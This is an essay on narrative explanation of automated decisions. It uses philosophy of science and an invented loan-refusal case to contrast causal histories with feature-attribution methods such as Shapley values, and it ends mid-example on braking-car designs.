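# Narrative explanations of AI decisions

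## What a narrative explanation is

A narrative explanation accounts for one particular event by recounting the earlier events that caused it. Historians explain wars and revolutions this way, as do geologists and evolutionary biologists when they work out how a mountain range formed or why a species died out. A narrative can also explain a decision that software makes about a person. For example, someone whose bank has turned down her loan application can ask what earlier events led to the refusal. The usual methods for explaining such decisions instead give each piece of information the software had about the applicant a score for its contribution to the result. Researchers call this feature attribution.

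This report uses a definition of narrative explanation from work on science teaching. In *A Theoretical Framework for Narrative Explanation in Science*, Norris, Guilbert and colleagues (2005) asked whether teachers could explain nature to pupils through stories, and found that advocates of the practice had usually not examined the basic concepts. On their account, a person gives a narrative explanation of an event by recounting the events that led up to it. The narrator cites unique events to explain other unique events and claims that some of them caused others. The outcome makes sense because of its place in the series, although the earlier events need not have made it certain.

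A narrative explanation rarely lets anyone predict an outcome. It works backwards from a known outcome to the events that led to it, which Norris and colleagues call "retrodiction". Their example is the bighorn sheep of the Rocky Mountains. A biologist can list some of the more important events that led to the animal, but hardly anyone could have predicted it, even knowing all of those facts.

Norris and colleagues distinguish explanations that clarify a meaning, justify a choice, describe a process or state a cause. Narrative explanations are causal. A bank that writes "we do not lend to applicants who score below our limit" has justified its refusal but has not explained how this applicant came to score below the limit. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of social-science research for people who build AI systems, also treats explaining an event as identifying its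 causes, perhaps by comparing it with some alternative outcome, and then selecting a few of those causes to pass on.

### Annals, chronicles and narratives

Many texts report events in chronological order without explaining any of them. In a 1980 essay, the historian Hayden White compared annals, chronicles and historical narratives as three ways of recording the past. Later writers on narrative have kept the distinction, though they define the categories slightly differently.

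Annals are lists of events by date. White's best-known specimen comes from the abbey of St. Gall, in what is now Switzerland, and Halsted (2023), in *The Greater Annals of St. Gall*, has translated the abbey's fullest set. The entry for 709 reads "Hard winter. Dux Godfrid died." The next year was a hard one with poor crops, 711 is blank, and 712 brought floods. A modern reader will suspect that the winter had something to do with the crops, but the scribe wrote down no such link. (The annals do not stay quite so bare. Halsted points out that later scribes often implied a connection between signs in the sky and events on earth, as with a comet in 975 and the deaths of three monks straight after it.)

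A chronicle lists events that concern one subject. Norris and colleagues give a chronicle of the atom: Dalton proposed his atomic theory in 1803, Thomson announced the discovery of electrons in 1897, Rutherford proposed the nucleus in 1911, and Bohr published on the structure of atoms in 1913. A reader can't tell from this list whether Rutherford's work depended on Thomson's.

The standard example of a narrative comes from the novelist E. M. Forster, and Velleman (2003) discusses it in *Narrative Explanation*. "The king died and then the queen died" reports two deaths, but if the queen died "of grief", the first death helps to explain the second. The philosopher Noël Carroll, whose view Velleman sets out at length, holds that the earlier event must be necessary for the later one in the circumstances, but need not be sufficient. Carroll's test case is Aristarchus, who many centuries before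 Copernicus proposed that the earth goes round the sun. If Aristarchus did not influence Copernicus, even indirectly, the two discoveries are a striking coincidence and not a narrative. Velleman disagrees, and thinks a good storyteller could make a story of them without inventing a causal link. Their disagreement is about what makes something a story, though, and an applicant who wants to know why the bank refused her is asking for causes. Carroll's condition is the right one for her purposes.

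Readers readily infer causes that a text doesn't state, so the line between a chronicle and a narrative is harder to draw than the definitions suggest. *Narrative ordering and explanation* (Morgan, 2017) gives a short sequence in which the Queen died, the King came to the throne and the Princess ran away. Most people assume that the Queen's death prompted the other two events. When Morgan puts the King first, his accession seems to prompt the others, although the sentence contains the same three events and no word such as "because".

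### Particular events, kinds of event and causes

Norris and colleagues name eight elements of narrative: particular events, a narrator, "narrative appetite" (the reader's wish to know what happens next), past time, structure, agency, purpose and a reader. In their account, a text is more of a narrative the more of these elements it has, and one that arouses little narrative appetite may simply be a badly told story. They suspect that particular events, past time and agency matter most.

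Norris and colleagues call a particular event an event-token, or token event, as opposed to a type. People saying hello is a type of event, and President Bush saying hello to Prime Minister Berlusconi in Italy in July 2003 is a token of it. A text can be a narrative explanation only if it recounts token events. Norris and colleagues tested their framework on two pieces of science writing. The first, which a British report on science education had put forward as an "explanatory story", describes how particles behave when salt dissolves, iron rusts or water evaporates. They found no token events in it. Salt always dissolves this way, so the passage has no before and after, and they classed it as description. The second, from a popular book by Peter Ward, recounts the arrival of a comet and the end of the dinosaurs in what is now Texas. It presents a series of particular past events, so they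 accepted it as a narrative explanation even though Ward had imagined the scene.

Farrell (2024), in *Causal properties of narrative explanations tell us what they are*, takes a narrative to represent a particular event together with the relevant events before it, and treats narrative explanation as a special case of causal explanation. Putting a process into the form of a story does not change what explains it. In Farrell's example, one can tell how petrol enters a car's tank and becomes the energy that moves the car, with a beginning, a middle and an end, but the mechanism still explains the movement. Philosophers disagree about which cases call for a narrative explanation and whether general laws underlie every one.

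A simple working test for whether one event caused another is to ask whether the later event would have happened without the earlier one. The answer is a counterfactual, a statement about what would have been the case if something had been different. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* similarly describes counterfactual reasoning as simulating other causes to see whether the event still occurs. The test has exceptions, but it is good enough to begin with.

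A person who asks "why?" also tends to have an alternative in mind, called the contrast case. Norris and colleagues take an example from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's theory of questions. Someone who asks why birch trees lose their leaves in the fall may want to know why birches do and pines don't, or why the leaves drop in the fall rather than the spring, and these two questions have different answers. A refused applicant usually wants to know why the lender refused her rather than approving her.

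### A refused loan

The following case is invented, and the figures are chosen to be easy to add up. It needs a few terms from machine learning.

A model here is a mathematical formula with many adjustable numbers. Training adjusts those numbers using earlier loans until the formula's results fit what is known about who repaid. The facts that go into the formula, such as an applicant's debt, income, and time in her job, are its input features. The formula produces a score, in this example between 0 and 1, that is higher for people who seem more likely to repay. The lender chooses a cutoff and makes the decision by comparing the score with it. The formula in this example stays fixed after training, so two applicants with the same features receive the same score.

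A woman who owes 4,000 euros applies for a loan. A credit bureau had earlier merged her file with another person's, which raised her recorded debt to 31,000 euros. The merged file gives her a score of 0.48 instead of the 0.71 she would have had with the correct file. The lender refuses her because its cutoff is 0.60.

She could receive either of two explanations. The table sets them next to each other; the rows do not correspond across the columns.

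| Feature scores | Narrative |
|---|---|
| Average score of applicants: 0.68 | The credit bureau merged her file with another person's. |
| Debt: −0.23 | Her recorded debt rose from 4,000 to 31,000 euros. |
| Income: +0.05 | The model's score for her was 0.48; it would have been 0.71 with the correct debt. |
| Employment: −0.02 | The score fell below the lender's cutoff of 0.60. |
| Her score: 0.48 | The lender refused the loan. |

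The left-hand column is a feature attribution. It starts from the average score and adds or subtracts an amount for each feature. Roughly speaking, a program calculates each amount by comparing the model's results with and without that feature. The total is her actual score (0.68 − 0.23 + 0.05 − 0.02 = 0.48). Each line in the right-hand column reports an event involving her file or her application, and each event helped cause the next.

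Both columns are correct and both identify debt as the problem, but they suggest different remedies. She would conclude from the feature scores that she should pay off debt. But she can pay off only the 4,000 euros she owes, which would leave 27,000 euros on the file. An applicant who really owed 31,000 euros and matched her in every other feature would get the same scores, and for that applicant the advice would be sound. She learns from the narrative that she should ask the bureau to correct the record. If it does, and nothing else changes, her score returns to 0.71 and she clears the cutoff.

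The feature scores show some things that the narrative leaves out, for instance that her income helped her and that her employment record counted slightly against her. She may want to know this if the bureau refuses to correct the file or takes a year to do it.

The merger passes the counterfactual test, because the lender would have approved the loan if the bureau had kept the files apart. It also fits Carroll's condition of being necessary in the circumstances without being sufficient. The merger would have done the applicant no harm if the other person had owed only a few hundred euros, or if the lender had set its cutoff at 0.45. Nobody at the bureau could have known at the time that the merger would lead to a refusal. Norris and colleagues cite the philosopher of history Arthur Danto on this point: a chronicler who writes as events unfold cannot know which of them will turn out to be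 significant, because that depends on what comes later. The bureau's log is a chronicle in Danto's sense. The merger was one of thousands of routine entries in it, and became the beginning of a story only after the lender refused the loan.

Some AI researchers use the word "narrative" for something different. Cedro and Martens (2026), in *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations*, build on Norris and colleagues and argue that explanations of AI decisions should take narrative form. By an "XAI Narrative" (XAI is short for explainable AI) they mean a connected text about a prediction and the features behind it. Their example is also a credit decision. It starts with the requested amount of 3,632 euros, which counts against the applicant, then gives her age of 22, which offsets most of that, then her rented home and other details, and ends with a good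 credit rating. By the definition above, this is a feature attribution in prose, because the items it connects are all features of a single application, present at the same moment. A text of this kind about the woman with the merged file would start with a debt of 31,000 euros and could not trace it back to the bureau.

### Whether an explanation needs an agent

Agency, one of the elements that Norris and colleagues rank highest, fits decisions by software badly. They define it as actors causing and experiencing events and bearing responsibility for what they do, where the actors are human beings or other moral agents. A trained model is a formula, so if narrative explanation required agents at every step, it would exclude most causal accounts of the model's output.

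Norris and colleagues' borderline case is a story by the Italian chemist Primo Levi about a single carbon atom. As Overland's *On life before and after Auschwitz* (2015) outlines it, a pickaxe frees the atom from limestone in 1840. The atom drifts through the air in a carbon dioxide molecule until a leaf takes it in, and after many further changes it ends up in Levi's brain as he writes. Norris and colleagues grant that the story has events, a narrator and some suspense. But an atom has no motives, feelings or prospects, and they think this lack of agency "dulls the sense of narrative considerably". They add that the story refers to several scientific processes but gives no scientific explanation.

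The missing agent does not seem to be the reason for that. At the end of Levi's story, the atom replaces another carbon atom in a nerve cell and helps guide his hand to the final full stop. Had the earlier atom stayed where it was, the cell would presumably have worked just as well and Levi would have made the same mark. So the atom's travels do not explain the full stop. If they had really happened, they would explain how this atom came to be in that cell, since each stage of the journey made the next one possible. Whether the story explains an event depends on which event one wants explained and whether it depended on the earlier ones, not on whether anyone had a motive.

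Other cases also suggest that a narrative explanation does not need agents. The literary scholar H. Porter Abbott, whom Norris and colleagues discuss, imagines the story of a planet that a huge asteroid knocks out of its orbit, and proposes to speak of "entities" in narratives instead of characters. The collision would fully explain the planet's new path. When Norris and colleagues list the scientific questions that come closest to demanding a narrative explanation, they include how the earth's moon and the Italian Dolomites formed, and neither involved an agent. The animals in Ward's passage about the comet do not count as agents by their own account. And when they discuss narrative explanation in particular, they identify token events and past time as central and do not mention agency. They are not wholly consistent, because their closing discussion includes agency among the primary elements,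 but the better reading of their work is that a story without agents can explain just as much, even if it may engage readers less.

The applicant's case shows this. Suppose a program at the bureau merged the two files overnight because the names and dates of birth matched, and no employee looked at the result. Her debt still rose because of the merger, and the lender still refused her because of the debt. Every later step would have been the same if a clerk had merged the files by hand. The clerk's involvement would matter to the separate question of who should answer for the mistake, because to settle that the applicant needs to find a person or an organisation behind the event.

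## Why a chain of causes explains, and when one is needed

The story of the merged file mentions a few events but no general rule about credit bureaus or loans. Most philosophers of science in the mid-twentieth century would have considered that a fault. They held that explanations require general laws, and that a story is at best an incomplete sketch of an explanation.

### Hempel's argument for laws

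Hempel gave this view its best-known form in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation and Other Essays in the Philosophy of Science* (1965).

1. A good answer to "why did this happen?" must give grounds for expecting the event, if not with certainty then at least with reasonable probability.
2. A report of earlier events gives no such grounds by itself. It does so only together with a general law, which connects events of one kind with events of another.
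3. To explain an event is therefore to derive it from laws and from the conditions that held beforehand. With strict laws the event follows logically, and with statistical laws it follows with some probability.
4. A story reports particular events in order and states no laws.
5. So a story explains its ending only if the narrator tacitly assumes laws, strict or statistical, that link each stage to the next.

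Hempel's stock example is a car radiator that bursts on a cold night. The conditions are that the radiator held water without antifreeze and that the temperature fell well below freezing. The laws are that water expands when it freezes and that metal of a given strength breaks above a given pressure. Anyone who had known all this in the evening could have predicted the burst. Hempel thought that any sound explanation could have been used to predict the event if someone had had the information early enough. Narrative explanations rarely meet this standard.

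He did not dismiss them, though. He called an account by successive stages a "genetic explanation", and his main example is the sale of indulgences, by which the medieval Church released people from penances. In 877 a pope promised absolution to crusaders who died in battle. Later popes extended the benefit to people who paid for a soldier instead of going themselves. When the crusades declined, the Church looked for other ways to raise money and introduced a jubilee indulgence, first held in 1300 and meant to recur every hundred years. It brought in huge sums, and the popes cut the interval to 50 years, then 33, then 25.

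In Hempel's view, this history differs from a chronicle because general truths about people connect each stage to the next. People who fear purgatory will pay to avoid it, and people tend to repeat what has rewarded them. These truths account for only part of each stage. For instance, they do not explain why the interval was 33 years rather than 40. The historian simply describes the rest, such as the decline of the crusades, because later stages depend on it.

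The merged-file story has the same structure. The lender's formula and cutoff work like strict laws, while the merger and the other person's debt are plain facts.

The philosopher of history William Dray thought that Hempel's model missed the value of the steps between cause and effect. In his example, an engine seizes up because of a leak in the oil reservoir. One could cite a law that engines with such leaks fail, but a person understands the failure much better on learning that the oil drained away, the pistons ran without lubrication, and friction heated and expanded the metal until the parts locked. Hempel agreed that the account by steps explains more, but his reason was that the smaller laws behind the steps also explain why the larger law about leaks holds. He added that historians also need stages because usually no law connects the first stage directly with the last, so the narrator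 has to supply further facts along the way. This passing remark comes close to the account of narrative explanation that Farrell gave almost sixty years later.

### The patient with paresis

Michael Scriven, another philosopher of science, disputed the first step of the argument, that an explanation must give grounds for expecting the event. Paresis is a brain disease that causes paralysis and dementia. Only people who have had syphilis develop it, and only a small share of them do. Suppose a mayor develops paresis, and his doctor explains it by his untreated syphilis. A doctor who had known about the infection years earlier should still have predicted that the mayor would not develop paresis.

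Hempel replied first that a necessary condition does not in general explain anything. Nobody wins the Irish Sweepstakes without buying a ticket, but buying one does not explain why a particular man won. His second reply was that the doctor leaves part of the explanation unsaid. Perhaps only some people are susceptible to paresis, and the mayor was one of them. Syphilis and susceptibility together would have made the disease predictable. The mayor's illness may be the only evidence that he was susceptible, but Hempel did not consider the explanation circular, because the doctor uses the illness as evidence for a premise, not as a premise itself.

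The lottery reply is less damaging than it looks because it changes the question. The ticket explains why this man won and his brother, who never bought one, did not, but not why he won rather than another ticket holder. Similarly, syphilis explains why the mayor has paresis and his healthy deputy does not, but not why the mayor has it rather than another untreated patient. In *Causal Explanation*, Lewis also separates plain why-questions from contrastive ones. He holds that to explain an event is to provide some information about its causal history. On that view, the doctor explains something by mentioning the syphilis, whatever the odds of paresis were.

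The appeal to susceptibility has a different weakness because it rests on a guess. Even if researchers established that chance alone determines which untreated patients get paresis, doctors would still rightly explain the disease by syphilis.

Philosophers disagree about how probable a cause must make an effect in order to explain it. Sober's *Contrastive Causal Explanation and the Explanatoriness of Deterministic and Probabilistic Hypotheses Theories* recounts that Hempel held that a hypothesis cannot explain an event to which it gives a probability below 0.5, while Wesley Salmon and Richard Jeffrey held that it can, even when the probability is very low. Hempel's threshold has odd results. If 51 in every 100 file mergers led to a refusal, a merger could explain a refusal. If the bureau then hired more staff and the figure fell to 49, a merger could no longer explain a refusal, although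 it would have done the same damage to the applicants whom the lender still refused. A cause can raise the probability of its effect without making it high, as the mayor's syphilis does by raising his probability of paresis from zero to something small.

Salmon later described two concepts of explanation along these lines. For Hempel an explanation is an inference, and for Scriven it is a statement of causes. Someone who takes the causal view must still say what a narrator has to establish about each earlier event. Noël Carroll's useful condition is that the earlier event must have been necessary in the circumstances. The mayor's syphilis easily meets this condition even though most people with syphilis never develop paresis, because he would not have developed it without the infection.

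Many events meet Carroll's condition. The mayor would not have developed paresis if he had never been born, but no doctor would mention his birth when explaining the disease. A narrator can use the condition to decide which events may go into the account, but not where to start or how much to include.

Hempel's laws, along with rougher regularities, still serve as evidence for a causal story, even if they are not part of it. A person needs some general knowledge of how such things happen to know that a later event would not have happened without an earlier one. The doctor relies on medical evidence that paresis never occurs without syphilis, and the lender can run the formula again with the correct debt. This is close to Scriven's own view that someone who challenges an explanation may need to hear the laws that support it, but a person who only asked "why?" does not.

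### What makes a causal explanation a narrative one

The doctor's answer names one cause and is hardly a story. If stories explain by citing causes, a narrative explanation may just be a longer causal explanation. Velleman starts from the same doubt and finds the difference in the emotional resolution that a story gives its audience, but that has more to do with how stories persuade than with how they explain. Several philosophers of science have looked for the difference elsewhere.

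In *Essentially narrative explanations*, Roth (2017) proposes testing whether the same explanation could be given in a form other than narrative. The burst radiator can be explained with a story about a driver who forgot the antifreeze, but the conditions and the laws explain the burst just as well without the story. The same is true of Farrell's car engine. In the loan case, the step from a recorded debt of 31,000 euros to the refusal can also be written without narrative, as a formula and a cutoff. The steps from an ordinary application to that recorded debt are harder to recast, because no law leads from applying for a loan to having a stranger's debts on one's file.

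The test sorts cases but doesn't show what about an event makes the difference. Roth's own answer concerns how people describe events. Some descriptions of an event refer to a later one, such as "the 40th President of the United States starred in *Bedtime for Bonzo*". Nobody could have known this when Ronald Reagan made the film in 1951. Roth argues that only a narrative can explain what such sentences report. He adds that the wars, revolutions and famines historians explain have no standard definitions like those of chemical elements, and so have no ready-made laws either.

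Farrell replies that the backward look is a by-product. Anyone who explains a particular event by its causes has to look back from it, whether the explanation is a simple causal one or a long history. The loan raises a further difficulty for Roth. Refusals are highly standardised, since a lender issues thousands of them in the same form, yet this one seems to need its history because it came about in an unusual way.

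John Beatty, a philosopher of biology, does look at the route. Ereshefsky and Turner set out his view with a branching diagram in *Historicity and explanation*. An event A could lead to B1 or B2, and B1 could lead to C1 or C2. In fact, A led to B1 and B1 to C1. In Beatty's terms, C1 was contingent upon B1 because it depended on B1, and contingent in itself because it might not have happened even after B1. A narrative suits such a history because the narrator can follow the path and point out at each fork what might have happened instead. Eric Desjardins, who has worked with Beatty, assigns probabilities to the branches. If each of the two steps had a probability of 0.5, then C1 had a probability of 0.25 at the outset. If the step from A to B1 had a probability of only 0.2, then C1 had a probability of 0.1.

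Beatty uses "might not have happened" to mean that the past did not determine the outcome. He and his co-authors write that history only really matters in a world that is not deterministic. Ereshefsky and Turner object that people in a deterministic world would still not know most of the facts and would still want to know how something came about. Farrell makes the related point that scientists who believe in determinism still write narratives. Lending software supports these objections. The formula in the loan example gives the same score to the same file every time, and the overnight program that merged the files may have followed its rules just as strictly. Even if every step from the application to the refusal was determined, the applicant can't understand the refusal without hearing about the merger.

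If we drop the claim about determinism and keep only the idea that the outcome depended on earlier events that could have been different, too much counts as narrative, as Ereshefsky and Turner show. Suppose a piece of copper dissolved because someone put it in sulfuric acid. The person could have done otherwise, and then the copper would have stayed whole. This is a standard example of explanation by law, yet it has all the contingency left in Beatty's account without the claim about determinism.

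Kim Sterelny argues that the need for an account of the actual sequence of events depends on how easily the outcome could have failed to occur. Robust processes would have led to the same outcome by many different routes. By 1914, he argues, so many conditions favoured a European war that the assassination of Franz Ferdinand made little difference, because some other incident would have started one. But if a navy loses a battle because its admiral has a stroke at the crucial moment, studying the two fleets as they were before the battle would not reveal why it lost. Ereshefsky and Turner use Sterelny's robust cases against Beatty, because in these cases historians explain outcomes that were highly probable all along.

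The contrast applies to lending. If the lender had stopped making small loans that week, it would have refused the applicant whatever her file contained, and the merger would be irrelevant to the refusal. In the original example, the refusal depended on one clerical error.

Farrell, however, finds a gap in Sterelny's contrast. Suppose a cat starts to push a glass vase off a table just as someone bumps into the table and an earthquake shakes it. The vase would have fallen even without one or two of these causes, so its fall was hard to avoid. But the fall came from three unrelated histories that happened to converge, not from a robust process, so explaining it requires tracing all three. An application could fail in the same way if the merged file, a mistyped income and an expired identity document were each enough to get it refused. The refusal would have been nearly inevitable, but the applicant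 would still need to know about all three mistakes to correct them.

Adrian Currie distinguishes simple narratives, which give little detail and treat the event as an instance of a regularity, from complex ones, which give a lot of detail and do not treat the event that way. Farrell objects that a simple narrative is just an explanation by law, and that Currie does not say why a complex one should need so much detail. In later work, Currie suggests that some things are more "peculiar" than others, meaning that the ways they could change depend on the processes that produced and maintain them. Farrell replies that this is true of everything, so it cannot distinguish the cases that need a narrative.

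Ereshefsky and Turner think this emphasis on contingency leaves out continuity. They say a historical narrative follows one central subject along a path with a direction. In their example, the subject is the Hawaiian archipelago. The islands lie in a line because the Pacific plate has drifted north-west over a hot spot in the earth's mantle. Kauai is about five million years old, Oahu about three million, and the island of Hawaii only 400,000. They contrast this with a story in which Ada carries a shopping bag onto a train. The bag reminds Benson, another passenger, that he needs groceries. He gets off and buys apples at a shop, and Cecilia sees him and buys some too. Each event depends on the one before, but Ereshefsky and Turner find the story "not sufficiently explanatory" because it lacks a direction and a subject that persists.

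This seems too strict. If Cecilia really would not have bought apples without Ada's shopping bag, we learn from the story how she came to buy them, even if few people would find it interesting. Chains that pass from a bureau to a model to a lender often look like this one, and it would be a mistake to reject them because they lack a central subject. Farrell has a looser version of the idea, in which a narrative may include any event that involves the central subject or is causally relevant to an event that does. She also rejects the wider view that a story explains by being coherent. Scientists require any hypothesis to be coherent before they will consider it, but its coherence gives them no reason to think it is true.

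### Farrell's account

Farrell proposes that a causal explanation becomes a narrative explanation under two conditions. The thing being explained must be a token event, and its causal relation to the first relevant cause in its history must be unstable.

She takes her notion of cause from the philosopher James Woodward. One factor causes another if, in at least one set of background circumstances, changing the first factor alone would change the second or its probability. Because one set of circumstances is enough, some causal relations hold more widely than others. A relation that holds in few circumstances is unstable. Missing a bus, for example, leads to a marriage only if many other conditions are met, whereas heating a pan of water makes it warmer in almost any kitchen.

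An account begins with the first relevant cause, which depends on the question and on what people already know about the subject. Farrell's example is a hypothesis by the anthropologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy about how humans came to cooperate, use language and understand one another's minds as they do. Hrdy asks why our lineage developed these capacities when its nearest relatives did not. She therefore starts with the last ancestor that humans shared with chimpanzees and bonobos, and the first relevant cause is that ancestor's mental capacities.

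Those capacities are certainly among the causes of ours, but they explain very little by themselves, because the same starting point also led to chimpanzees. Let *b* be the ancestor's capacities and *e* the capacities of modern humans. The probability of *e* given *b*, Pr(*e* | *b*), is hardly different from Pr(*e*), the probability without that information. So Hrdy adds the events in between. A change in the environment favoured cooperative breeding, in which adults other than the mother help to raise the young. Children could then take longer to develop and grow larger brains, and natural selection could act on what those brains could do. Each event she adds should raise the probability of *e* given all the events in the story so far.

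Events that were part of the unstated background thus become part of the explanation, and the whole becomes more stable than the bare link from beginning to end, though not necessarily very stable. This also answers Farrell's question to Currie about why narratives have so much detail, since each relevant detail makes the outcome more probable. Ereshefsky and Turner prefer "thicker" narratives, which include more of the causally relevant events, because these bring the path "into sharper focus". Farrell thinks the gain in probability explains why a sharper focus is better, which the metaphor alone does not.

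On this account, tracing the causes of such an event produces an explanation with a beginning, a middle and an end, so the narrator does not choose the narrative form for effect.

### The loan worked through

The case of the merged file shows how the probabilities work. All the figures that follow are invented. The question is why the lender refused the applicant rather than approving her, and the story starts with her application. Without an application there would have been no refusal, so the application is a cause. But it is an unstable one, since most applications end in a loan. Say that the lender refuses one applicant in five:

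Pr(refusal | application) = 0.20

Now add the merger. Suppose that 27,000 euros of extra debt would push any of this lender's applicants below the cutoff, but that the bureau often notices its mistakes. Out of 80 mergers like this one, nobody corrects 45 before the lender scores the application, and all 45 applicants get a refusal. The bureau repairs the other 35 files in time, and the lender refuses 7 of those applicants for ordinary reasons, the usual one in five. That makes 52 refusals out of 80:

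Pr(refusal | application, merger) = 0.65

Finally, add that nobody corrected her file before scoring. Only the 45 cases remain, and all of them ended in refusal:

Pr(refusal | application, merger, no correction) = 1

The relation between applying and being turned down was unstable, but adding the two missing events to the account raises the probability of rejection to 1. That figure depends on the formula and the cutoff, which stay in the background. The probability would never get so high in a history of the evolution of the human mind.

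Farrell judges a narrative explanation by three standards: how much the events in it raise the probability of the outcome, how good the evidence is that each event occurred, and how good the evidence is for each causal link. The table applies these standards to the loan.

| Event | Probability of refusal so far | Evidence that it occurred | Evidence for its link to the refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
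| She applied. | 0.20 | The dated application | The lender scores every application it receives. |
| The bureau merged the files. | 0.65 | An entry in the bureau's log | The other person's 27,000 euros appear on her file straight afterwards. |
| Nobody corrected the file before scoring. | 1 | The lender's copy of the file, which still shows 31,000 euros | The formula gives 0.48 with 31,000 euros and 0.71 with 4,000. |

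One kind of evidence can exist without the other. Studies of living monkeys support Hrdy's claim that cooperative breeding makes animals more tolerant about sharing food, but they do not show that our ancestors ever bred cooperatively. Similarly, an applicant might prove that mergers often lead to refusals but have no proof that anyone merged her file. She would then have a good hypothesis about her refusal, but not yet an explanation.

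Without the two demands for evidence, an invented explanation could satisfy the standard of probability. The claim that a loan officer disliked the applicant's surname and typed in a refusal by hand would also raise the probability to 1 in a single step, and only the records show that it is false.

The gains in probability are also a poor measure of how much each event contributed, because they depend on the order in which the narrator mentions the events. In the order above, the merger adds 0.45 and the failure to correct it adds 0.35. If the narrator first mentions that nobody corrected the applicant's file, the probability stays at about 0.20, since most files need no correction, and the merger then raises it to 1. The starting probability depends on what the listener already knows. Someone who knew that the applicant's correct score was 0.71 would have put the chance of a refusal well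 below 0.20. The total gain is still a fair measure of how much the whole story explains to a person with given knowledge.

Not every event in a true account raises the probability of the outcome. Suppose a clerk at the bureau noticed the merger and opened a request to correct it, but a colleague closed the request by mistake. The clerk's discovery made a refusal less likely, perhaps lowering its probability from 0.65 to 0.30. It still belongs in the account, because without it there would have been no request to close. Farrell says in one place that each added event should increase the probability and in another that additional events do so often but not always. The weaker statement is better, and the requirement to raise the probability should apply to the story as a whole.

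### Mechanisms, and questions that need no story

Some philosophers would call the path from application to refusal a mechanism. Stuart Glennan describes "ephemeral mechanisms", whose parts interact in regular ways although chance may have brought them together, perhaps only once. Farrell rejects this description for Hrdy's history, since some of its links are not regular and the path as a whole certainly is not. She thinks that calling something a mechanism explains it only if the whole works regularly. Glennan's phrase fits the loan better than it fits the human mind, because programs carry out nearly every step, and the bureau's matching rule and the lender's formula are both regular. But it would not help the applicant to hear that each program worked as designed. She needs to know that this file, with this error in it, passed from the bureau's program to the lender's before anybody looked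 at it.

Other people may not need a narrative to explain the same refusal. Suppose an analyst at the lender asks why the model refused rather than approved a file that showed 31,000 euros of debt. The first relevant cause is the file as the model received it, and its relation to the refusal is very stable. Any applicant with the same details would be refused on any day, whatever the reason for the debt, as long as nobody changed the formula or the cutoff. By Farrell's definition, this calls for an ordinary causal explanation, which the analyst can get from the formula and the inputs without asking where the inputs came from.

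## How feature attribution differs

An analyst who asks why a formula produced a refusal in a particular case usually gets a list of scores, one for each input. Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to calculate these scores. The most studied method is based on a 1953 game theory paper by Lloyd Shapley.

### The Shapley value

Shapley wanted a fair way to divide what several players earn together. He imagined that the players join one at a time, noted how much the total rises when each of them joins, and averaged these amounts over every order in which they could join. In machine learning, the players are a model's inputs, and the total is the difference between the model's output in this case and some baseline output. If the model has *n* inputs, the score of input *i* is

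φ(*i*) = Σ [ |*S*|! × (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* + *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

The sum runs over every set *S* of inputs that does not contain *i*. |*S*| is the number of inputs in the set, and *v*(*S*) is the model's output, measured from the baseline, when only those inputs are present. The right-hand bracket is what *i* adds to *S*. The left-hand bracket is the probability that, in a random order, exactly the inputs in *S* come before *i*. (An exclamation mark stands for the product of all whole numbers up to that one, so 3! is 6. By convention, 0! is 1.)

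Suppose a car brakes if its camera or its radar reports an obstacle, and both do. The output is 1 if the car brakes and 0 if it does not, and in the baseline neither sensor reports anything. With no reports the output is 0, and with one report or two it is 1. Two inputs can join in only two orders:

| Order | Camera adds | Radar adds |
|---|---|---|
| Camera, then radar | 1 | 0 |
| Radar, then camera | 0 | 1 |
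| Average | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The formula gives the same result. For the camera, *S* is either empty or contains only the radar, and the left-hand bracket is 1/2 both times. The camera's score is 1/2 × (1 − 0) + 1/2 × (1 − 1) = 1/2.

Shapley proved that only this rule has all four of the following properties. The scores add up to the total. An input that never changes the output gets 0. Two inputs that always make the same difference get the same score. If two games are added together, each input's score in the combined game is the sum of its scores in the two games.

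A formula needs a value for every input, so someone has to decide what it means for an input to be absent. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, describes the usual choices. One can replace the absent input with a fixed reference value, a value drawn at random from the data, or a value drawn only from cases that match this one in the inputs that are present. Drawing from all the data gives marginal scores, and drawing from matching cases gives conditional scores. The two are sure to agree only if the inputs are statistically independent.

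The choice of reference affects the scores even in tiny examples. Sarpong and Commey take a model that multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1. If the reference is 0 for both inputs, each gets 1/2. If the reference is 1 for one input and 0 for the other, all the credit goes to the input that changed. Both answers are correct because they compare the same output with different alternatives. The same model also describes a car that brakes only if both sensors report. A car that needs only one report would also get scores of 1/2 and 1/2, so the scores don't show whether one sensor would have been enough.

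A reference value is a kind of contrast case, but the person who runs the program chooses it, often without knowing what the listener wants to compare. *Contrastive explanation* (Miller, 2021) gives the example of a program that correctly labels a picture of a crow. Highlighting the beak, feathers, wings and feet is a reasonable answer to "why a crow?" but a poor one to "why a crow rather than a magpie?", because magpies have them too.

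Other methods do not use the orders. Gradient methods measure how steeply the output changes when an input changes slightly. The slope can be almost zero even where a large change would matter, so a variant called integrated gradients adds up the slopes along a straight line from the reference to the actual input. Perturbation methods such as LIME alter the input many times and fit a simple linear formula to the results. Computing a gradient takes one or two passes through the model, whereas exact Shapley values require an output for each of the 2ⁿ subsets of the n inputs. This is rarely feasible with more than about 20 inputs, so programs usually estimate the values from a sample or exploit the structure of the model.

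Feature attribution methods often disagree about the same output. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations was below 0.5, where 1 would mean they ranked the inputs identically. They conclude that every method makes assumptions and offer a ten-item checklist for reporting them. The checklist would help readers see why two sets of scores differ, but even fully documented scores omit much of what happened.

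### What the scores leave out

The scores do not show the order in which events happened. Shapley's method uses imaginary orders and counts them all equally, whatever order the signals actually arrived in. The scores also leave out the steps between input and output. Some methods do examine the inside of a model; conductance, for example, calculates scores for neurons in the middle of a network. But these scores are still shares of a total and do not show which event led to which. Finally, attribution starts with the input as the model received it, so it cannot identify an earlier clerical error like the merged credit file.

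Many researchers consider the missing steps a virtue. Sarpong and Commey list "implementation invariance" among the properties that people want from an attribution method, meaning that two models that give the same output for every possible input should get the same scores. This is sensible when asking how a function depends on its inputs, but it causes trouble when asking what produced one particular output.

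### Two designs for the same brakes

Engineers could build the braking car in at least two ways. In the camera-first design, the camera's signal takes 40 milliseconds to reach the brakes and the radar's takes 60. When both sensors send signals, the brakes are already on by the time the radar's arrives, so the radar's signal has no effect. In the simultaneous design, both signals take 40 milliseconds and apply the brakes together.

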